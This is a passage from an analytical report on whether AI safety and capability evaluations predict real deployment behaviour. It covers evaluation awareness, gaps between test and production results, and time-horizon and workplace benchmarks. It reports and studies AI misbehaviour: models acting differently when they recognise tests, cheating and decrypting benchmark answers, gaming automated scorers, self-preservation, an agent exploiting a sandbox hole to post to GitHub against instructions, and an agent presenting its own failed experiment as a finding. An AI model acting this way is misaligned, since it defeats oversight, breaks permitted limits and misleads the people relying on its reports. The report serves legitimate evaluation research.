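The simulation produces only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If a new model encourages users to depend on it a little more with every reply, the problem may not be visible in a single reply. Such a build-up could explain why the GPT-5.4 forecast for encouraging emotional dependence was too low by a factor of three, but so could a mismatch in the environment. Simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, and it requires a simulated user to answer each reply, which brings back the problem of simulated users being too polite and cooperative.

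OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, however serious they are. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to produce such behaviors and then correcting the estimated rate for that selection, but they have not yet tested this.

Old conversations also contain only what people asked of the old model. When a new model can do something for the first time, such as manage a bank account, users will give it tasks that don't appear in those conversations. The successful forecasts were all for successive models in the GPT-5 series, whose users mostly kept asking for similar things.

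## When the agent recognizes the test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they give the model few clues that it is in a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for three things that need to be measured separately: whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it mentions unprompted that it may be in a test, and whether it acts differently as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

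### Recognizing a test and saying so

Williams and colleagues measured both whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests and whether it remarked on them unprompted. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and labeled it as a test or real use. Monitors searched the chain of thought GPT-5.2 wrote while working. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for metagaming, meaning reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

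| Source of transcripts | Labeled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
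| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector identified almost every ordinary test, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Suppose a model misbehaved only when it classified a situation as real use, and did so as accurately as the detector. It would misbehave at 94.6% of opportunities in real use but at most 1.1% in ordinary tests, so the tests would understate the rate of misbehavior by a factor of at least 85. In simulated deployment it would misbehave at 94.9% of opportunities, so that forecast would be about right. This is a worst case, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may rarely consider the question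 while it works.

The figures for simulated deployment come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own users' conversations. A new model is less likely to mistake these conversations for its own, because an older model wrote the earlier replies. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that how much a real transcript looks like a test depends on which developer's model wrote it, and that regenerating the last few messages does not remove the effect. The effect may be small between successive models from one developer. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.2's conversations and forecast that 2.7 replies per 100,000 would show evaluation awareness. The real rate was 2.2.

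Li and colleagues also asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real conversations. They measured performance by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family. OpenAI's models scored 0.78 to 0.83, whereas the detector in the table would score about 0.97 on the same scale. How well a model appears to recognize tests therefore depends heavily on which tests and real conversations researchers choose.

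GPT-5.2 recognized the coding and mathematics tests when asked, but never mentioned being in an alignment test while doing them. It did mention this in about a quarter of the scheming tests, which check whether a model secretly pursues its own goals. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model that talks about tests this often might also do so in deployment, so the 80% is hard to interpret without knowing the same model's rate there.

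A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with publicly inspectable activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They compared the activations for prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator," and used the average difference to score how test-like other prompts looked to the model. In every model, at the best layer of the network, this score separated an honesty test from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test gave no sign of awareness. The score was also only weakly correlated, below 0.19, with whether a model remarked on being tested.

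Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from the institute's pre-release tests that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If a new model mentions being tested less often, its developer therefore can't tell from that alone whether the model notices fewer tests or just says less about them. Frequent mentions are also a problem. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because a model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

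### Acting on it

Recognition makes a test misleading only if it changes what the agent does. Evidence from earlier models suggests that it often doesn't. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior.

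Some recent models seem to react more strongly than earlier ones to being told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers just one variation, which had looked especially revealing in earlier tests.

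Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored whether awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. If awareness made the model more careful in some transcripts and more reckless in others, the effects could cancel out and leave the average result unchanged.

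### A gap in the unexpected direction

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' success in OpenAI's safety tests with their success in production. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. The production decisions used for comparison depended on a distinction similar to the one in the test. For example, a test with a note forbidding changes to a file might be matched with a real session in which an agent met a similar restriction.

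All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in production, some substantially so. A developer who relied on the tests would have underestimated how safe the agents were. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

This comparison is hard to interpret unless the production decisions were as difficult as the test cases. Decisions can involve the same distinction and still differ in difficulty, and people who write safety tests usually look for hard cases. Suppose an agent responds correctly to 95% of clear restrictions and 70% of ambiguous ones, both in the test and in production. If half the restrictions in the test are ambiguous but only a tenth of those in production are, it will score 82.5% in the test and 92.5% in production, a 10-point gap that has nothing to do with awareness of the test.

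Failures may also be easier to miss in production. The person who writes a test usually knows in advance which action is wrong, while a grader reading a real log has to work it out. So the two settings could differ in several ways at once, as Skelly's tanks and ponds did. Researchers could check for this by having people rate the difficulty of each decision without knowing which setting it came from, then comparing only decisions with similar ratings.

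In another experiment, Hsu and Arnesen avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by keeping to the evaluation setting and changing what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the test's correct objective or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. An agent's belief about the purpose of a test can therefore matter more than whether it recognizes the test. This could explain why the extra line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, because that line hinted at the objective by describing the benchmark as one that measures behavior.

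The experiment doesn't prove that wrong guesses cause the whole gap between tests and production. Telling an agent that a test is about respecting restrictions also reminds it to respect them, and such a reminder might help in real use too. An agent's own guess could have a smaller effect, since the agent may hold it only weakly. The link between wrong guesses and large gaps is also based on only six models, which probably differ in other ways.

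### Why the error can have either sign

Other studies have found that awareness of being tested makes models look safer. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated, and its covert misbehavior increased. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered the activations of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to make it more aware of evaluation, and its measured rate of self-preservation fell from 56.7% to 39.9%.

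Agents' guesses about what a test measures could explain why these results differ from those of Hsu and Arnesen. According to *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, an agent that thinks a test measures performance may put finishing the task ahead of safety, while one that thinks it measures safety may refuse tasks it could have done safely. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits.

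Models often guess wrong about what a test measures. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was completely mistaken about this in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo Research's tests for deliberate underperformance.

A simple model shows how the error depends on these guesses. Let *N* be an agent's rate of safe behavior in real use, *R* its rate when it correctly guesses that a test is about safety, and *W* its rate when it guesses something else. It guesses right in a share *p* of test runs and wrong in a share *q*. If it otherwise acts as it would in real use, and the test cases are as hard as real ones, then:

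error of the test = *p* × (*R* − *N*) − *q* × (*N* − *W*)

Suppose *N* is 80%, *R* is 95% and *W* is 50%. An old model that guesses right in 10% of runs and wrong in 40% will score 69.5%, which is 10.5 points too low. If its successor guesses right in 60% of runs and wrong in 10%, it will score 86%, which is 6 points too high. The developer will see an improvement of 16.5 points although both models behave equally well in production. Awareness can therefore make even a claim about the direction of a change wrong, and such claims are normally the easiest to get right. Knowing how often each model recognized the test wouldn't be enough to correct the result, because right guesses raise the score and wrong guesses lower it.

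A model may behave badly in a simulation even if it hasn't guessed the test's objective. Li and colleagues note that it may have realized its actions there have no consequences. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that models may also misbehave to give researchers what they seem to be looking for. Part of its evidence is that strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy raised one model's evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. This supports a connection between sycophancy and evaluation awareness, but is only indirect evidence about why models misbehave.

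Recognizing a test of ability can also make an agent's score too high or too low. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a test of web research and decrypted the answers, which would inflate its score. Fable 5.2 seems to have earned less in the vending simulation because it suspected that its suppliers were fake.

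People who play a business game also know that it is a game, and may take risks with a simulated company that they would not take with a real one. But every student in the studies by Wolfe and Roberts knew they were playing a game, and a bias that shifts all results equally does not change a correlation. If the game distorted some students' play more than others', the correlation of 0.25 with later salary already includes that effect. AI models differ in how easily they recognize a test and in what they think it is for, so an adjustment that works for one model may fail for another.

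### Making tests harder to recognize

The most obvious remedy is to remove the clues. Test designers can easily reword exam-style questions, but giving an agent realistic files and consistent tool responses takes more work. The tasks must also be believable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness depended on the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. A realistic office inbox may still look like a test if it contains everything an agent needs to blackmail an executive. The same study found that removing instructions to reflect on the situation eliminated awareness even in capable models.

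Safety tests are especially hard to disguise because they need to give the agent a chance to do serious harm, which is rare in ordinary work. Newer models also seem to be getting better at spotting tests, so a disguise that works now may not work for long.

*Deployment Awareness* argues that a model's ability to recognize real use matters more than its ability to recognize tests. A model with bad intentions could behave well by default and misbehave only when confident that the situation was real, so it would pass even a test it could not recognize. To catch it, a test would need to include whatever evidence convinces the model that it is in real use.

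Production-based tests partly achieve this because they start from real conversations. The 5.1% detection rate is encouraging, but it is an average over mostly ordinary chats. The rare conversations in which an agent could do serious harm may look much more like tests, and a low average could hide a higher detection rate among them. Developers should therefore measure recognition separately for these conversations.

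Developers can also build tests from known failures. After incidents with a long-running agent, OpenAI paused the agent's internal use and turned the observed failures into tests. It reports that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in production, which is the kind of link developers need to show. However, OpenAI also rebuilt its safeguards and added monitoring around the same time, so it is hard to know how much the tests contributed. Tests based on past incidents may also miss new kinds of failure.

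*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes another approach, keeping information about tests out of the text that models learn from. This might have prevented Fable 5.2 from recalling how the vending simulation computes demand. It would be less useful against clues in the test itself, such as a supplier who answers every email within seconds. Cam thinks filtering would help somewhat but acknowledges that the case for it relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments.

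In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) suggest doing the opposite and making real use look more like a test, so that a model with bad intentions is never sure it is safe to misbehave. This directly addresses deployment awareness. But an agent that mistakes a real company's database for part of a test might be more willing to delete it. If Hsu and Arnesen are right about objectives, the kind of test the agent suspects could also matter, since an agent that thinks it is being tested on speed may ignore a warning.

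### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Researchers can also change the model instead of the test. In activation steering, they find a pattern of activations associated with being evaluated and subtract it as the model runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recounts how Hua and colleagues used steering on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognized a test. Steering made the model behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the method can work when researchers know what behavior they are trying to recover. With an ordinary model they don't know, so they can't easily tell whether steering has revealed its real behavior or just disturbed it.

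Results with other models are mixed. In the self-preservation study, steering Nemotron toward awareness had a large effect, but steering it away from awareness barely changed the result. Awareness may not have been distorting the original measurement, or the steering may have failed to remove it. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could make a model return empty answers. Their attempts to reduce awareness did not consistently lower the rate of remarks about tests, though that rate was already close to zero.

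In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), plain instructions worked better than steering. The model had been trained to produce a particular marker in response to signs of evaluation. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the rate of the marker to nearly zero. Describing the scenario as deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Such statements are easy to add, but they are false in a test, and they may stop working on a model that learns this from published research.

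*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* raises another problem with steering, which usually treats awareness as a single quantity. Removing an agent's belief that a test measures ability could make the agent look safer, while removing its belief that the test measures safety could make it look more dangerous. A developer who suppresses both beliefs has no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

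### What OpenAI does

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) treats evaluation awareness as a question of external validity. Besides running a fixed set of tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and uses adversarial audits to look for hidden problems. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

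These methods have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them. An agent can recognize an audit like any other test. Monitoring during internal use records what the agent does in real work, but by then the agent may already be able to cause damage. OpenAI's employees may also give it different tasks than its customers will.

Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has also started to track the gap between safety tests and production directly. If the cases were well matched, this would show the size and direction of the error without anyone having to work out whether the agent believed it was being tested. But OpenAI can measure the gap for a new model only after deployment, and until then it has to assume that the gap will be similar to that of earlier models.

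## Test scores compared with results at work

An agent's skill may carry over from tests to real use as imperfectly as its safety does. People choose test tasks partly because they are easy to set up and score, so an agent may do worse on real work even if it never suspects it is being tested. In late 2026, OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI published results from their own offices, which are useful to compare with the best-known test of agents' skill.

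### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, scores the results with a program, and fits a curve:

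chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, but it can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

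Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. They estimate that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data under various assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time people need is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally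 hard for them, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's usual tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but are tidier than most work in those fields. Each has a clear goal and contains everything the agent needs. Real work often depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a codebase and cooperation with other people, and a program often cannot check whether it succeeded. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks.

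In November, METR added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

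OpenAI has counted how often agents complete the work its own researchers give them. It published the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
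| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

We can compare these rates with METR's by fitting the same curve to them, placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. For October, this gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, roughly a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

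Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports an even larger gap at 80% reliability. He compares a METR-based horizon of 26.7 hours for September with an OpenAI horizon of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. But he extrapolated the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a different index. That estimate is probably much too high, because METR itself measured a horizon of 27 hours in November at 50% reliability, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

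Even the factor of twelve doesn't measure how much METR's tests exaggerate, because the two organizations measured different things:

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, with clear goals | Whatever researchers chose to hand over |
| Human time | Mostly measured, with people new to the project | Estimated |
| Judge of success | A program, with people checking for cheating | An AI classifier |
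| Agent | One model at a time | Whichever models researchers were using |

An hour may represent different amounts of work in the METR and OpenAI figures. METR's contractors need time to learn the code, while an OpenAI researcher may already know it. If a newcomer took five times as long as the researcher, to use an illustrative number, OpenAI's 2.2 hours would correspond to 11 hours on METR's scale. A difference of that kind could account for much of the gap.

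Some real requests may also be impossible, such as fixing a bug that is in another company's software. Naam lists this among the objections to his argument. By contrast, most of METR's tasks have been completed by at least one person. If a quarter of OpenAI's requests were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 75% of the time, so even a perfect one would have no 80% horizon.

OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks researchers delegate may also have changed between March and October. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of delegated tasks and the rest are serving-code tasks, overall success rises from 36% to 47% although the agents are no better. Overall success could also fall without the agents getting worse, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

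The classifier adds further uncertainty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with the same main title as the November one, left tasks with an uncertain outcome out of its success rates. If a fifth of tasks were uncertain, a reported rate of 46% would be compatible with a true rate from 37% to 57%. The September post also counted successes in which a person had stepped in, which happened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures exclude such help, so a reader comparing the two posts could mistake a change in definition for a change in ability.

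The two organizations' estimates agree better on how fast the time horizon is growing than on how long it is. Fitting the curve to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so the horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months. METR's doubling time implies nearly fourfold growth over the same period. By the same calculation, the horizon at 80% reliability grew only about 1.3-fold, which is consistent with Naam's claim that agents are improving much more slowly at real work. That figure is uncertain because it uses results on tasks of two to eight hours to estimate success on tasks of about 15 minutes.

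### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It also tests models on work its employees regularly do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports results for six models on five categories of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would require from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

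In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, again grading by hand against the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

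A model that meets 82% of requirements on average may still complete few tasks in full. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 82%, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). At 65%, the chance is about 1%. In practice, a model that meets one requirement is more likely to meet the next, so the true chances are probably higher. Partly finished work can still save time, but somebody has to find and fix the mistakes.

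Mistakes in an agent's work may be hard to find. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the polished report might have believed it.

Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered, which makes it less surprising that no model met the standard on any task. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The scores on the remaining tasks are still informative, but they can't show what share of Epoch's work a model could take over.

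### How a program can pass work that a client would reject

A program that scores an agent's work checks only what its author thought to check. Suppose a website crashes whenever a customer leaves the address blank. The automated test submits a blank address and passes if the site keeps running. An agent can pass by handling blank addresses properly, but it can also pass by turning off all address checks, which would let the shop send parcels to addresses that don't exist. It could also write a fix that works but is so convoluted that nobody else can maintain it. The maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, would probably accept only the first fix.

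METR found in follow-up work that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. An automated score is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much of the work is usable. The limit isn't strict, because automated scoring can also reject good work, as it did when an agent found a loophole in an airline's booking policy.

Automated scores can also rank agents in the wrong order if clients would accept a larger share of one agent's passing work than of another's. Suppose agent A passes 80% of its tests and a client would accept 50% of what passes, while agent B passes 70% and the client would accept 70% of what passes. B then produces usable work 49% of the time and A 40%. This could easily happen if A's developer had trained it heavily on similar tests, because training rewards anything that passes. METR has people review runs that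 look like cheating and corrects their scores, but that doesn't catch code that passes without cheating and is too messy to use.

Replacing the program with an AI judge may not solve the problem. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful with success rates from AI classifiers, including OpenAI's.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to early results in a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 automated 1.7%, despite scoring 57–58% on a broad test of cognitive abilities. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the reasons for failure are still useful. About 46% of the failures were work below a professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete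 or malformed. A program can detect a missing or unreadable file more easily than an amateurish design.

### Why some professions may change faster than others

Scoring may also help explain why AI has advanced faster in some professions than in others. Developers improve agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and a scorer rewards the successful attempts. Practice at programming can be very close to the job, because the agent can use real code, real tools and the kind of automated tests that programmers use. For law or interior design, a developer has to simulate clients and invent a way to score the results. The agent gets better at the simulation, but it gets better at the real job only to the extent that the simulation resembles it. If this argument is right, poor simulations hold back progress in many professions, even where the work is no harder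 than programming.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. At Epoch itself, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

But the same pattern would appear if developers had put more effort into programming and mathematics, as Epoch AI says they have. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on this setup, although the data are too limited to be sure. If that is the reason, a task's being easy to check is not enough for fast progress. Success at OpenAI also varied from 79% to 25% within a single field, so the differences within fields need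 explaining as well as those between professions.

Defenders of test scores can argue that, in software at least, rising scores have been followed by real gains. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on grading the agents. OpenAI's September post describes teams that used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions, which suggests that researchers found the agents useful.

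It is harder to tell how much faster research has become. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers changed roughly eight times as much code as before, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly leveled off. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still complained of agents' poor judgment and "AI slop." More code is therefore weak evidence of more progress. A shortage of computing power could also limit the number of experiments, even if agents do their part well.

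METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the final product, Anthropic's models, was improving faster. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that the models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR measured the improvement with benchmarks of clearly defined tasks. If those scores overstate how useful the new models are at work, the estimated gain is also too high.

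The reply is convincing for software, but it doesn't refute the argument about other professions, because that argument predicts that software would benefit first. Gains in a field without good automatic checks would be a better test. Graphic design at Epoch is one small example. Epoch uses AI for some of its basic chart-making, but when it gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included too much information. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same assignment.

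## Criteria for trusting a simulated evaluation

Developers can borrow methods for comparing two settings from ecology and management research. Ecologists give a lake and an enclosure the same treatment, and management researchers measure how much a business game improves on predictions from students' grades alone. The numerical results of these studies don't carry over to AI agents, so a validity coefficient of 0.25 between a business game and later salary doesn't show how well a simulated shop predicts an agent's behavior in a real one.

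Agents are easier to study than ecosystems or people in one respect, because a developer can copy an agent exactly and run one copy in a simulation and another in real use. If their behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the setting must be the cause. Both copies need the same instructions, tools and notes as well as the same model. An agent that keeps notes during real use will also soon differ from the copy that was tested.

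Agents are harder to study in other respects. Algae cannot recognize an experiment, and business students always know they are playing a game, but an agent may or may not realize it is being tested. Its developer may also have trained it on many similar simulations, so a high score may partly reflect that practice.

Developers also replace models within months, which leaves little time for follow-up. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) covers models available up to mid-2025, which were out of date by the time the review appeared in October 2026. Researchers can combine results from successive models, but the models are not independent of each other as 82 graduates are, because three versions of one developer's model probably share many weaknesses.

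The nine criteria below are this report's own proposal and not an established standard. Several of them rest on only one or two studies.

### 1. Name the claim

A simulation can be accurate for one claim but not for another that sounds almost the same. In the smart-home trials by Zhan and colleagues, none of the simulator's 240 passes were failures in reality if the researchers waited for the light to settle. But 20 were failures if they checked the software's reported state at a specified moment, and 42 were if they used a camera to check the light itself at that moment.

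Before testing, the developer should write down the claim the simulation is meant to support, including the behavior, the intended deployment, the time of measurement, and whether the claim concerns a direction, a ranking, a rate, a kind of failure or a cause. The claim should be specific enough that a colleague could say what real result would prove it wrong. "The agent is safe for customer service" is too vague to meet this standard, but "The agent will grant unjustified refunds in fewer than 3% of complaints in its first month" meets it.

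### 2. Change only the setting

Nothing else should differ between the simulation and real use, because any other difference may explain a gap in results, as the water and leaf litter might have in Skelly's tadpole experiment. Limits on how long the agent may work are easy to overlook. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that most tests stop an agent after a fixed time or number of steps. It cites cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising as agents processed more text, up to 50 million tokens. A developer that stops the agent at one million tokens in simulation but not in production would fail this criterion, because the agent might do better in production only by working longer.

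These limits should therefore be the same in both settings, as should the model, instructions and tools. The developer should also split the real runs into two random halves and compare them. If the halves differ by 3 percentage points, a similar gap between simulation and real use is not evidence that the simulation is wrong.

### 3. Cover the time over which the behavior develops

Enclosed experiments seem to predict fast, direct responses best, and short tests of agents are probably limited in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, although the task's public rules called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this agent spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the barrier meant to block outside access, and then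 posted its results on GitHub. A half-hour test would have ended before the agent found the hole.

Longer jobs also give an agent more chances to fail. If it makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 10,000 steps, it will make at least one in 0.5% of 50-step tests, but in 39% of 5,000-step jobs:

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A developer could extrapolate from short tests in this way if the risk per step stayed constant. The risk may rise, though, since OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. To check, the developer can plot failures per thousand steps against run length. The simulation is too short if the line is still rising at the end.

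### 4. Beat the naive baseline

Another simple forecast may be harder to beat than the naive baseline. Zhan and colleagues built a method to predict which trials that passed in software would fail with real devices. In a second round of testing, it beat a baseline that used only average failure rates in all eight sessions, with a mean squared error of 0.088 compared with 0.200. But a simple table of each device's past delays had an error of 0.034 and beat the new method in seven of the eight sessions.

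The developer should choose the scoring rule and a baseline in advance. The baseline should be the strongest forecast that takes little effort to produce. The developer should then compare the simulation with this baseline on every behavior it tracks. For a ranking, the baseline could be the models' order on a general index of ability. A simulated shop that only reproduces this order does not improve on the baseline.

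### 5. Check the results with other simulators and with people

Replacing the model that plays the customer can change an agent's score by several points, so a developer should not rely on a single simulator. But agreement between simulators doesn't prove much either. Zhan and colleagues added a second simulator, which gave the same result as the first in every case that both could evaluate. Its clock was too coarse to evaluate the 40 fastest trials. Requiring a pass from both simulators therefore excluded only those trials, which lowered the share of passes that failed in the real home from 30 of 160 (18.8%) to 21 of 120 (17.5%).

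People should repeat a sample of the runs and check the scorer. Caban cites a comparison of automated graders with two human annotators, measured by κ, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.84. Agreement with the annotators was 0.57 for a single AI judge, 0.43 for a panel of three AI judges, and 0.05 for a program that looked for expected phrases. An evaluation fails this criterion if replacing one of its parts with a person or another simulator changes its conclusion.

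### 6. Measure what the agent thinks is being tested

An agent's belief about a test's objective can raise or lower its score, so the developer should have a separate copy of the model read each run and identify what it seems to measure. The developer can then repeat the test with the correct objective and with a wrong one, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

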